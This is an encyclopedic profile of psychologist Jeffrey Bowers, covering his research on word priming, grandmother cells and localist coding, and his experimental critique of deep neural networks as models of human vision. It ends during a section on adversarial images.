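# Jeffrey Bowers: his career in cognitive psychology and his critique of neural networks as models of the mind

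## Training, posts and the Bristol research group

Jeffrey Bowers is a cognitive psychologist and a professor at the University of Bristol. For more than twenty years he worked mainly on memory for words, reading and speech. He then became a prominent critic of the claim, common in neuroscience and artificial intelligence research, that deep neural networks are the best available models of human vision and language. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues set out the case against this claim for vision in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2022).

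Bowers objects to the way researchers compare neural networks with people. In his University of Bristol staff profile, *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, he writes that they "often draw causal conclusions from correlational studies". They score a network on how well it predicts people's behaviour or brain activity, and take a high score to mean that it works the way the brain does. He reports that when his own group deliberately changes a factor to test a hypothesis, the networks consistently fail to match people. He still uses such networks in his research. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers*, he called himself a fan of them "in a lot of ways" and said his goal was to improve them.

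### Neural networks, generalisation and symbols

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighting each one by the strength of its connection, and passes a number on. A deep neural network (DNN) has many layers of these units. The pixels of a photograph go in at the first layer, and an answer such as "cat" comes out at the last.

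An algorithm sets a neural network's connection strengths during training. Usually, researchers show the network an example and compare its answer with the right one. The algorithm then adjusts every strength slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions, often millions, the network gets most answers right.

Good answers on the training examples prove little, because a large enough network can memorise them. Psychologists care more about generalisation, which means applying what was learned from some examples to new cases, including cases unlike the examples. On *People*, the web page that introduces his group, Bowers includes an example from one of its members, Ryan Blything. Someone who learns the new verb "text" can say "texted" without ever having heard it.

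Researchers have long disputed how people apply what they know to new cases, such as putting the new verb "text" into the past tense. Symbolic theories hold that the mind builds its representations from parts that stay the same in every combination, as letters do in words. A rule such as "add -ed to a verb" then works for any verb, because it applies to verbs in general. Non-symbolic theories have no such parts or rules. They hold that all knowledge is stored in the strengths of connections between units, and that people can produce "texted" because "text" resembles other verbs they have already met in the past tense. The parallel distributed processing (PDP) school of the 1980s took the non-symbolic view, and most deep neural networks follow it.

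The two theories make different predictions about cases far from anything in training. In its description of Bowers's largest project, the University of Bristol cites the psychologist Gary Marcus for the claim that a system needs symbols to generalise "outside the training space", beyond the range its examples cover. A non-symbolic network that generalised as broadly as people do would remove a main reason for believing that the mind uses symbols.

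### From Toronto to Bristol

Bowers earned a BSc in psychology from the University of Toronto in 1987 and a PhD from the University of Arizona in 1993. At Arizona he worked with Daniel Schacter and Kenneth Forster on long-term priming, in which reading a word once tends to make it easier to identify later, often with no memory of having read it before. Psychologists class this as implicit memory because the earlier experience affects performance rather than recollection.

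He spent 1993 and 1994 as a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, at the Montreal Neurological Institute and the Centre Hospitalier Côte-des-Neiges. He worked there with Daniel Bub on letter-by-letter reading, a disorder in which brain damage forces a once fluent reader to identify words one letter at a time. From 1994 to 1998 he was an assistant professor at Rice University in Texas. He then moved to Bristol as a lecturer and has worked there since.

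PDP was only a few years old when Bowers did his doctorate, and he told Brain Inspired that he found it exciting. The big argument in psychology at the time was over whether the mind represents each familiar word with a single unit or spreads it over many. Bowers was at least open to the first idea, which was less fashionable, and his experiments on word recognition grew out of that argument.

Bowers's department at Bristol has changed its name twice, so his papers list several addresses even though he has worked there continuously. It was the School of Experimental Psychology when he returned to the PDP debate in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), and the School of Psychological Science by the time of *Deep problems*. In 2025 the university merged that school with neuroscientists from three other parts of the university, according to its *About the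 School of Psychology and Neuroscience*.

In *Research Grants*, Bowers lists ten awards since 1999. The first was £33,661 from the Economic and Social Research Council to study how the two halves of the brain recognise written words. A grant of £184,400 followed in 2002 to compare two kinds of neural network model of word identification, a decade before the deep learning boom. From 2007 to 2010 he co-led the Bristol part of Sound to Sense, a £2 million European training network on speech recognition by people and machines. The Leverhulme Trust then funded two projects on how minds and networks represent what they know. The second, worth about £250,000 and shared with Colin Davis, used simulations to find out why some units in a network come to respond very selectively.

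Another grant from those years, about £200,000 from the Nuffield Foundation, funded a randomised trial of a method for teaching reading. The trial belongs to a separate line of his work, on education, which has involved him in two long disputes. In a 2016 paper, *The Practical and principled problems with educational neuroscience*, Bowers argued that brain research had produced no new and effective teaching methods and was unlikely to, partly because a child's abilities are easier to measure from behaviour than from the brain. Paul Howard-Jones and colleagues replied that he had misdescribed the field, in which psychological and neural explanations complement each other and teachers' expertise has a part. Bowers maintained his position in *Psychology, not educational neuroscience, is the way forward for improving educational outcomes* (2016). The other dispute is over phonics, the teaching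 of reading through the links between letters and sounds. Bowers objects in *Applied Research* that English spelling also records meaning. For example, the ending "-ed" looks the same in "jumped", "played" and "painted" although it has three pronunciations. With his brother Peter Bowers, who works at a literacy centre in Ontario, he favours Structured Word Inquiry, which teaches children this logic and is the method in the Nuffield trial. In 2020 he went further and argued that the evidence does not show systematic phonics to be better than the common alternatives. Jack Fletcher and colleagues answered that the research consistently supports explicit phonics teaching as one part of a fuller reading programme. Bowers accepts in the title of his response that children need to learn how letters map to sounds, so the remaining disagreement is over how well the trials support one way of teaching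 this.

### Generalisation in Mind and Machine

Bowers's arguments about educational neuroscience and neural networks both come from his view that people turn to brain science or computer science and skip the psychology. In the Brain Inspired interview he recalled the excitement after 2012, when a DNN named AlexNet recognised photographs much better than earlier systems had. Papers soon claimed that such networks were the best models of human vision, while citing almost nothing from psychology journals. The PDP modellers of the 1980s had tried to explain psychological findings, but the new networks came out of computer science, and researchers who related them to the brain mostly tried to predict the activity of neurons. Bowers described the absence of psychology as "the big empty space that I decided to walk into".

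The European Research Council (ERC) awarded Bowers an Advanced Grant of 2.5 million euros for the project "Generalisation in Mind and Machine", which ran from September 2017 to August 2022. Advanced Grants go to established researchers on the strength of their record, and Bowers's was one of four that the University of Bristol announced together.

CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, opens its record of the project with the question "Is the human mind a symbolic computational device?" The plan had three parts:

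- The team would pick tasks that, according to supporters of symbolic theories, nobody can generalise on without symbols, and see whether non-symbolic networks manage them anyway.
- It would favour tasks on which psychologists already know in detail how people perform, in vision, memory and reasoning among other areas, so that the comparison had a firm human side.
- It would develop new learning algorithms to make symbolic networks more plausible as biology, because critics often dismiss them as less plausible than non-symbolic ones. Bowers rated this the riskiest part and potentially the most important, since new computational principles might change the understanding of how the brain learns and also make networks more powerful.

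The first part is a fair test if a network succeeds, since Bowers had argued for symbols for years and chose tasks on which a network's success would count against him. A failure is harder to interpret. A network can fail because it lacks symbols, or because it had the wrong training images, too few layers or an unhelpful training goal, and only further experiments can separate these causes.

In *Senior Research Associate*, a job advertisement from early in the project, Bowers planned for four postdoctoral modellers, one research assistant to run experiments on people, and two PhD students. His team would ask what networks reveal about the brain, unlike the large community trying to make networks perform better for practical purposes. The work would cover object recognition, word recognition, short-term memory and games.

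In practice, the project focused mostly on vision. CORDIS's *Generalization in Mind and Machine* lists about three dozen papers, preprints and conference contributions, and a large majority concern how people and networks see. A handful deal with speech, reading aloud, grammar or working memory, and no title mentions games. The work closest to the plan's third part is a 2019 paper by Ivan Vankov and Bowers on training networks to encode symbols so that they can handle new combinations of familiar parts. The project therefore produced much more evidence about where image-recognising networks differ from people than about what a brain-like symbolic system would look like. Bowers then led a smaller project at Bristol on learning in simple neural networks, from March 2023 to August 2024.

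### The collaborators

*Deep problems* has thirteen authors. Besides Bowers, ten were researchers or students in his group, and few had trained in the study of vision.

Gaurav Malhotra was the senior figure among them. His curriculum vitae (Malhotra, 2023) lists a computer science degree from Thapar University in India, two years writing telecoms software, and a PhD in psychology at Edinburgh on how speakers come to reuse sentence structures they have just encountered. He came to Bristol in 2012 to study decision-making and describes himself as co-lead on the ERC grant from 2018. In 2024 he joined the University at Albany in New York State as an assistant professor. *Q&A With Gaurav Malhotra* (Frick, 2026) reports that he runs the Computational Cognition Lab there and is still comparing people with machines. In one current study, participants learn what invented "Franken-objects" are for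 and then judge distorted versions of them. Their judgements show which features they had stored.

Marin Dujmović came to Bristol from the University of Zadar in Croatia, where he had studied human reasoning. His doctorate there, awarded in March 2023, compared visual representations in people and neural networks. The University of Bristol's *Mr Marin Dujmovic* lists him as a senior research associate in the School of Psychology and Neuroscience. His recent papers include two on nerve damage from chemotherapy, and he leads a British Academy project on reasoning that runs until September 2027.

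Guillermo Puebla studies how people and neural networks represent relations between things, such as whether two shapes are the same. He did his PhD at Edinburgh with Alex Doumas and Andrea Martin, and worked with Bowers in 2021 and 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. After a short time at Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, he became an assistant professor at the Universidad de Tarapacá in 2023.

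As an undergraduate, Valerio Biscione worked on simulated societies of agents whose neural networks evolved, and for his PhD he worked on decisions under time pressure. As a research associate at Bristol, he then studied which features of human perception emerge in networks without being built in. The University of Bristol's *My Research Team* still lists him as a current member.

The careers of the other six, as the group recorded them around 2023, were these:

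| Collaborator | Background and interests | Role at Bristol | Next post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeff Mitchell | Computer processing of language; prediction of eye movements in reading | Senior research associate | Lecturer in computer science, University of Sussex |
| Benjamin Evans | Models of neurons and of how their connections change; software for simulating light-sensitive proteins | Senior research associate | Lecturer in computer science, University of Sussex |
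| Ryan Blything | How people extend what they know about words to new forms | Research associate, 2017–2020 | Teaching associate in psychology, Aston University |
| Milton Llera Montero | Biologically plausible networks; how neurons might implement symbols | PhD student, finished 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher, IT University of Copenhagen |
| Federico Adolfi | Hearing in people and machines; the computational difficulty of mental tasks | PhD student, finished 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher, Donders Centre, Nijmegen |
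| Christian Tsvetkov | How people and DNNs represent faces | PhD student | Postdoctoral researcher in psychology, University of Warwick |

Mitchell matters beyond the vision work, because he and Bowers also ran the early experiments on whether networks learn language as people do.

John Hummel, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, is the best-known outside author of *Deep problems*. Hummel holds that the ability to perceive and reason about relations is, along with language, the main thing that separates human thought from that of other animals. This idea recurs throughout the group's experiments on shape. The project's four advisers were Marcus, whose claim about the training space the project set out to test; Matthew Botvinick, director of neuroscience research at Google DeepMind; Robert French of the French national research centre CNRS; and Kim Plunkett, who directs a laboratory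 at Oxford that studies infants.

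## From word recognition to the coding of knowledge in neurons

Much of Bowers's early research continued the work on priming he had begun at Arizona. Even people with amnesia show priming for words and pictures they cannot remember seeing a few minutes earlier, which many theories of memory had trouble explaining. Bowers held the view, shared by few memory researchers, that priming is perceptual learning. On this account, reading a word changes the part of the visual system that recognises written words, making the same word easier to recognise next time. Seeing a picture has the same effect on the system that recognises objects.

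### Experiments on reading

If reading a word changes the reading system, learning a new word might also change how people read familiar words that look like it. In 2005 Bowers, Davis and Hanley had participants practise typing invented words such as "banara", which differs from "banana" by one letter. They then sorted familiar words by meaning, and were slower on words like "banana" that resembled one they had just practised. The researchers concluded that similar words compete during recognition. The Psychonomic Society's *Sleeping on banara and the fate of banana* describes a later version of the experiment, which compared 20 familiar words that resembled a newly learned word with 20 that did not, and repeated the tests after a night's sleep.

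In *Is banara really a word?*, Qiao, Kenneth Forster (with whom Bowers had worked at Arizona) and Witzel pointed out that competition between words explains the delay only if "banara" has become a word in the participants' mental dictionaries. Otherwise, a recent memory of typing "banara" might cause the delay by interfering.

In 2004 Stadthagen-Gonzalez, Bowers and Damian studied whether people read a word faster because they learned it early in life. This is hard to test, since most words that children learn early are also common, and people read common words faster. They therefore tested academic psychologists, chemists and geologists on the technical words of their own fields. A chemist has read "carbon" far more often than "dragon" but learned "dragon" much earlier. If only frequency mattered, chemists should read "carbon" faster. The experts read the two kinds of word equally quickly,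 and Bowers takes this as evidence that early learning has a lasting effect of its own. The result is weaker evidence if practice stops helping once a word is very familiar, because chemists would then gain little from having read "carbon" more often.

In a 2009 study, Bowers, Mattys and Gage tested people who had learned Hindi or Zulu as children, moved to the UK and forgotten the language. With training, about half learned to distinguish speech sounds in that language that other English speakers cannot tell apart. As with priming, people kept knowledge that they could not consciously recall.

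### Localist and distributed coding

Competition between "banara" and "banana" is easy to explain if each word has its own unit, as in the interactive activation model that James McClelland and David Rumelhart built in 1981. In that model, units for pen strokes feed units for letters, which feed the word units, and the word units compete. A new unit for "banara" would therefore slow down the unit for "banana".

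Psychologists call this localist coding, because one unit stands for one familiar thing. The unit can still respond weakly to similar things, as when the word "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue". But each unit is most active for its own word, so a researcher can tell which word the model has recognised by checking which unit has passed a threshold.

In distributed coding, a network represents each thing, such as a word, as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns, so no single unit identifies the word. Because similar things have overlapping patterns, what the network learns about one thing helps it with others like it. PDP modellers used this overlap to explain how people can read a new word such as "blap".

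Overlap becomes a problem when a network has to hold several things at once, as people do when they remember a list. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem, now known as the superposition catastrophe, in 1986. Suppose a network has four units and can represent four words. Each digit below is the activity of one unit.

| Word | Distributed code | Localist code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DOG | 1100 | 1000 |
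| CUP | 0011 | 0100 |
| SUN | 1010 | 0010 |
| HAT | 0101 | 0001 |

With the distributed code, DOG and CUP add up to 1111, as do SUN and HAT, so the sum does not identify which pair the network is holding. With the localist code, each of the six possible pairs has a different sum. For example, DOG and CUP give 1100, while SUN and HAT give 0011.

These four words produce only one clash, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the vocabulary and the length of the list. A network can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by producing whichever familiar words best fit the blend. Bowers pointed out in 2002 that people cannot be remembering "blip-blap" this way, since neither half is a familiar word.

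### The dispute over grandmother cells

PDP modellers commonly objected that the brain contains no units like those in localist models. Neuroscientists call a neuron that codes for one familiar thing a grandmother cell, a name that comes from a joke. In Zimmer (2009), a column for the magazine *Discover*, the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin tells his students about a surgeon who removes all 18,000 neurons that respond to a patient's mother. The patient still remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but not who cooked them.

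Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* in 2009 that neuroscientists had dismissed the idea too quickly. In 1969, Charles Gross and colleagues had reported a neuron in a monkey's brain that responded selectively to hands. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga later recorded from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Zimmer reports that in Quian Quiroga's first such study, 132 of 993 neurons responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to only one person or thing. One neuron fired for every picture of the actress Halle Berry, including one of her in a Catwoman mask, and for her written name.

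Bowers thought a distributed code should produce neurons that respond to most faces, whereas the observed neurons responded to one in a hundred. He also argued that a neuron that responds to several things can still be a grandmother cell. It might respond weakly to similar things but pass its threshold for only one thing, like the unit for "blue".

Quian Quiroga did not think he had found grandmother cells. His electrodes picked up about 100 neurons at a time and he showed about 100 pictures, so the Halle Berry neuron might have responded to many things he never showed. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a 2010 reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland used estimates by Quian Quiroga and colleagues to make the same point. Each familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 neurons, or about two million in total, in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus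 and is important for memory. Each of those neurons probably responds to between 50 and 150 different things. Bowers had suggested that the things a neuron responds to might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that if a neuron responds to at least 0.2% of all the things someone can recognise, and all of those are really one thing, then the person can recognise at most 500 things (1 ÷ 0.002), whereas people recognise far more.

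Plaut and McClelland's main objection was that nobody can say what counts as one thing. Bowers had presumably never seen this morning's piece of toast before, so he could not have a neuron for it. He could have a neuron for toast in general, but it would respond in the same way to white and brown toast, and sometimes the difference matters. If he instead had a separate neuron for every piece of toast he had ever eaten, recognising the next piece would depend on many of them together, which is distributed coding. They also denied that PDP theory requires each neuron to respond to many unrelated things. PDP networks learn whatever code suits the task, and some tasks favour more selective units than others.

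Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and brain recordings together but doubted that real data can separate localist from distributed codes. They placed the two on one continuum and proposed using sparseness to measure where a code falls. A code is sparse if only a small share of neurons respond to any one thing. They interpreted the evidence as suggesting that the brain may use distributed codes in the first sensory areas and sparser ones higher up.

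Bowers repeated his answer to the toast argument in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. He says that the theory covers only familiar categories. On his account, McClelland needs a neuron for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise a neuron for tulips in general is enough, and the look of this tulip comes from all the other neurons active at lower levels of the visual system.

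He made the same point against Chang and Tsao, who reported in 2017 that monkeys code human faces by the combined activity of about 200 neurons. Chang and Tsao took this as evidence against grandmother cells, but the monkeys did not know the people in the pictures. Bowers, Martin and Gale restated the objection in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* (2019).

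The reply deals with the shortage of neurons, but it also narrows the localist claim. If the look of a particular tulip depends on many neurons, then much of what a person sees has a distributed code, and only naming it "tulip" is localist. A reader of the blog post added that a neuron for a whole class of things is not a grandmother cell, since a grandmother is one person. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother cell idea, describes plausibility as too weak a test of success. The recordings are compatible with some grandmother cells, but the estimate of 50 to 150 things per neuron fits a sparse distributed code better.

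### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers next asked why a brain would have such selective neurons, and found a possible answer in the superposition catastrophe. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis trained a small PDP network to hold words in short-term memory. When it had to hold one word at a time, each unit responded to many words. When it had to hold several, some units came to respond to a single letter or word, and more units did so when the network had to hold more words at once.

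In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues next tested whether such a network could also remember new words. They adapted a model by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut that receives a list one item at a time and then reproduces it in order. Each word had an opening consonant, a vowel and a closing consonant, with ten options for each, making 1,000 possible words. The network had 30 input units, one for each option, 30 matching output units, and 200 hidden units between them. The researchers varied the number of training words (30 or 300) and whether the network received them singly or in lists of up to nine.

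| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Hidden units selective for one letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word at a time | 30 words | 81% | None |
| One word at a time | 300 words | 100% | None |
| Lists | 30 words | Very poor | None |
| Lists | 300 words | Nearly as good as for familiar words | Yes, for 14 of the 30 letters |

The network that learned lists drawn from 30 words kept a distributed code. Bowers and colleagues think it resolved ambiguous blends in favour of words it had been trained on, and so failed on new ones. With 300 words, this no longer worked because too many combinations could produce the same blend. The network then learned units for single letters, such as one that was active for every word containing "k" and almost inactive for the rest. Those units could represent new words as easily as old ones.

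The researchers also tested whether selective units appear simply because a task is hard. They went back to single words and made the task harder by cutting the hidden units from 200 to as few as 10. Training then took ten million trials, but no strongly selective units appeared. They also switched off selective units one at a time. On average, this made the network fail on 25% of the words containing the unit's letter and almost none of the others. The effect varied widely between units. Removing one unit for "i" made the network fail on every word containing that letter, but removing the only unit for "x" caused no errors, so the network must have had another code for "x" as well.

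These results are also relevant to Quian Quiroga and Kreiman's proposal to measure codes by sparseness. An average word strongly activated 14% of the hidden units in the network with selective units and 20% in the network without them. The two networks differed little in sparseness even though only one had selective units, so a measure of sparseness can miss differences in selectivity.

The simulations are good evidence that holding several things at once can push a network towards localist units, but weaker evidence about grandmother cells. Most of the selective units stood for letters, and the input layer already had a separate unit for each letter, which made it easy for the network to learn letter-selective units.

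### Object detectors in image networks

Computer vision researchers were meanwhile finding selective units too. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to classify scenes and reported that some of its hidden units had become object detectors, although the training included no object labels. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the usual kind of DNN for images.) They took the 60 images that activated a unit most and asked people what the images had in common. If more than 75% of the images shared a label, the unit counted as an object detector. A unit with lamps in 50 of its top 60 images would score 83%.

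In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), with Bowers as senior author, checked such claims against a much larger set of images. They recorded the activity of more than 5,000 hidden units in AlexNet as it processed 721,536 correctly classified photographs from 1,000 categories. For each unit, they measured the hit rate (the share of a category's images that activate the unit above a threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all other images that do so).

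The top 60 images are little evidence of either rate. An average category in this set has about 720 images, so a unit's top 60 images could all be lamps while it misses the other 660. Lowering the threshold catches more lamps but also includes more images of other things. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 7,200 images wrongly classed as lamps, ten times the number of actual lamps.

AlexNet's most selective units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. A few units from two newer networks did no better, although other researchers had described them as object detectors. Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and they found no units nearly as selective as those in Bowers's memory networks. The superposition account predicts this difference, because an image classifier processes one picture at a time and has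 no blends to separate.

### The critique of Bayesian models

Bowers had already criticised Bayesian models for fitting data too easily. These models treat the mind as a near-optimal statistician that combines what it expects with what it perceives. A modeller has to choose the expectations (priors), the probability of the evidence under each possibility (likelihoods) and the value of each decision's outcome (the utility function). In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argued that modellers can adjust all three until the model fits the data. For example, if people mistake blurred words for common words more often than a model predicts, the modeller can raise the prior for common words. If a model can be adjusted to fit any result, no result can show that it is wrong. Bowers and Davis also argued that Bayesian models rarely predict data better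 than simpler alternatives.

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them. They also criticised Bowers and Davis for not comparing the Bayesian approach with a specific alternative. In their view, a Bayesian model explains a behaviour by showing that it is a good solution to a problem people face. This does not require people to be optimal at everything.

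Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that researchers do not keep to this distinction in practice, and instead present a Bayesian model's fit to the data as evidence that people are close to optimal. Griffiths and colleagues are right that one bad model cannot refute a whole framework, and it is fair to ask critics for a better model. But neither point shows whether a particular model would have fitted equally well if the data had come out differently. Bowers later asked the same question about DNNs.

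### Deep networks and symbols

In a 2017 article for *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Bowers extended his work on coding to deep networks. He argued that these networks challenge PDP theory, even though they descend from PDP models and usually learn by the same algorithm. He thought that they often learn localist units, and that they fail on the tasks that supporters of symbols had always said required symbols.

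One of his examples of a localist unit came from a network trained to write text from *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. The unit switched on after an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one. Another example was a hidden unit in AlexNet. Researchers used an algorithm to generate the images that activated it most, and these looked like lighthouses. But such images do not show how many real lighthouses the unit would miss, and the 2020 study by Bowers's own group gave evidence against the idea that AlexNet's hidden units detect objects, so this part of his 2017 argument now looks weak for image networks.

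The argument about symbols depends on generalisation outside the training space. Someone who learns to repeat "one" and "two" can also say "duck" when shown a picture of a duck, although the picture has nothing in common with the sounds. Bowers thought that PDP models had seemed to generalise well because researchers rarely tested them on cases like this. Botvinick and Plaut's memory model recalled lists of six letters, and more than 99.9% of the lists had not appeared in training. But the training had included every letter in every position. When Bowers and his colleagues kept a letter out of one position in training, the model did poorly on lists with the letter in that position.

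Written words raise the same difficulty. Many PDP models have separate units for "D in first place" and "D in third place", so DOG and GOD share only the unit for their middle letter. A model that has learned COW cannot recognize it in BROWNCOW, where the same letters are in sixth, seventh and eighth place. Davis's symbolic model uses one unit for each letter wherever it occurs, and represents order by how active each unit is. HOLE therefore produces the same relative activity across its four letter units on its own and inside CATHOLE.

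Bowers found the same limits in the deep networks of the time. In 2016, Graves and colleagues had trained networks to find routes on one map and then tested them on another, the London Underground. Standard networks failed, and a network succeeded only when the researchers added an external memory that stored items separately from its connections. Bowers counts this memory as a symbolic system. A PDP supporter could reply that the network still learned from examples how to use the memory, so the result shows that networks need a better memory but leaves open whether the mind uses symbols.

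He gave a similar example from vision. A DNN that had learned to recognise an object in one part of an image often failed to recognise it in another, so researchers had to train it on the object in many positions. People do not seem to need this. Bowers, Vankov and Ludwig had reported in 2016 that someone who learns a new object in one position can recognise it in another straight away.

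## Vision: controlled experiments against benchmark scores

Bowers's own group later weakened the example about position. In 2021 Valerio Biscione and Bowers reported that, after suitable training, a standard image network can recognise a new object in places where that object has never appeared. Bowers and colleagues accept this in *Deep problems*, but add that nobody had tested whether the networks do this the way people do. The rest of the article is about the same gap between matching human abilities and working the way people do.

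Researchers who call DNNs the best models of human vision usually rely on three findings: DNNs classify photographs more accurately than any other model, best predict which objects people will misclassify, and best predict how the brain responds to pictures. Bowers and colleagues grant that DNNs lead on all three measures but deny that this makes DNNs good models of human vision.

### How Brain-Score works

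Their main example is Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. One of its tests uses recordings from two macaques that looked at thousands of images of objects, such as cars and fruit, on unrelated backgrounds. The recordings come from inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Brain-Score runs the same images through a network and looks for the weighted sum of its units' activities that best predicts each neuron's response:

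predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here each *a* is the activity of one unit, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted by linear regression. The score rises as the predictions get closer to the real responses.

The experimenters had varied the size, position and orientation of the objects, but Brain-Score averages the results into a single score for the network. It also averages the results for photographs and line drawings in a study of human behaviour by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which removes the comparison they had used to find out how much networks rely on shape. Bowers calls this a prediction-based experiment, because it measures how well a model predicts responses without testing which features of the images produce the prediction. In a controlled experiment, a researcher changes one factor and compares the results.

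The benchmark also had little data when the article appeared. The IT score came from five studies with three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top ten on a test of the first visual area of the cortex (V1), with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another V1 test, with 0.245. More recordings could solve this problem, but they would not answer the objection that prediction is the wrong test.

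### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in different ways. A network could likewise predict the brain's responses from features the brain does not use, as long as those features occur in the images together with the ones it does use.

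Shape and texture usually occur together, since things shaped like elephants have elephant skin. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues separated them by giving the outline of a cat the texture of an elephant. People tend to call such an image a cat, but a DNN classified it as an elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

Marin Dujmović led a test of whether a network that uses the wrong features can still match the brain. He used representational similarity analysis (RSA), another common way of comparing networks with brains. For every pair of images, RSA measures how different the activity they produce is in the network, and how different it is in the brain. The score is the correlation between the two sets of differences.

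Dujmović and his colleagues added a small patch of pixels, whose position indicated the object's category, to each photograph from the macaque experiment and trained a network on the altered photographs. They then varied where the patches went. When categories that produced similar activity in the monkeys also had patches close together, the network's RSA score rose to about the level of networks trained on the unaltered photographs, even though this network was classifying objects by their patches.

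Because the patches are artificial, the result shows that a high score can be misleading, but not how often it is. Later work gives more reason for concern about the scores of ordinary networks. In a 2024 study cited in *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), Malhotra and Bowers found that Brain-Score's predictions for IT and another visual area depend largely on the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects.

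*Deep problems* also gives a theoretical reason to expect differences between human vision and the networks, though only experiments can show what they are. Human vision evolved under many pressures, and people use it to grasp things, find their way and reason as well as to name objects. Most of the top networks on Brain-Score had learned only to classify.

### Shortcuts and shape

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested whether networks still rely on shape when a simpler cue also identifies the object. They took 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, enlarged each to 224 by 224 pixels, and replaced one of its 50,176 pixels. The new pixel's position and colour varied slightly from image to image but stayed close to values specific to the category. A network could therefore learn either what aeroplanes look like or where the "aeroplane" pixel tends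 to be.

The researchers used VGG-16 and ResNet-101, standard networks from 2014 and 2015 that had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs. They then trained both networks on the altered images and tested them in three ways. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Test images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Pixel typical of the right category | Nearly perfect |
| Pixel typical of another category | At or below chance |
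| No added pixel | Near chance, with ResNet-101 somewhat better |

A network that relied on shape would have done about equally well on all three. Accuracy below chance means the network was systematically giving the category that went with the pixel. The usual techniques for preventing a network from memorising its training images made no difference. Replacing the first layer with fixed filters modelled on cells in V1 made the network depend less on the pixel, but its overall accuracy fell.

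This experiment is a weak comparison with people, who can barely see the pixel and so could hardly have used it. Malhotra et al. (2022), in *Feature blindness*, addressed this by teaching people and networks the same unfamiliar objects. Both the shape and another visible feature, such as the colour of one segment, identified each object's category. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features, while the networks relied more on those features than on shape, even after the researchers had trained a network to favour shape and frozen 49 of its 50 layers. They concluded that people bring a preference for shape to the task, whereas networks learn whichever features help them classify the training images. The participants had years of experience with real objects, however, so the experiment cannot show whether people are born with the preference.

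### Relations between parts, and between objects

Malhotra also led a study with John Hummel on how the parts of an object are arranged. They used line figures from an experiment that Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz published in 1996. Each figure had two altered versions. In one, a single line moved so that it joined its neighbour from below instead of above, which changed few pixels but reversed a relation. In the other, two lines moved together, which changed more pixels but kept every relation.

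In the 1996 experiments, people often mistook the second version for the original but rarely made that mistake with the first. The DNNs mistook both for the original, even after Malhotra and his colleagues explicitly trained them on such relations. This is stronger evidence than the pixel experiment, because people can easily see both changes and the two theories predict different errors. But the result may not hold for every kind of relation or training. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, reported that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations.

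Guillermo Puebla and Bowers studied whether DNNs can judge a relation between whole objects, in this case whether two shapes are the same or different. Other researchers had reported that they can, but had tested them on images very like the training images. In a 2022 paper, Puebla and Bowers used nine sets of images that differed in style, including irregular outlines, lines and arrows. Networks trained on the irregular outlines failed on most of the other sets. Some failed on a set even after training on all the others, as did a Relation Network, which is designed for reasoning about relations. People can do the task on any of the sets without training. Bowers's European project set out to test this kind of generalisation outside the training space.

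### Images made to fool networks

Researchers can generate images that look like meaningless patterns to people but a DNN confidently assigns to a familiar category. These adversarial images seem to show that networks and people see differently, but Zhou and Firestone challenged this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They asked people to choose a label for each image from a list of 48. About 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

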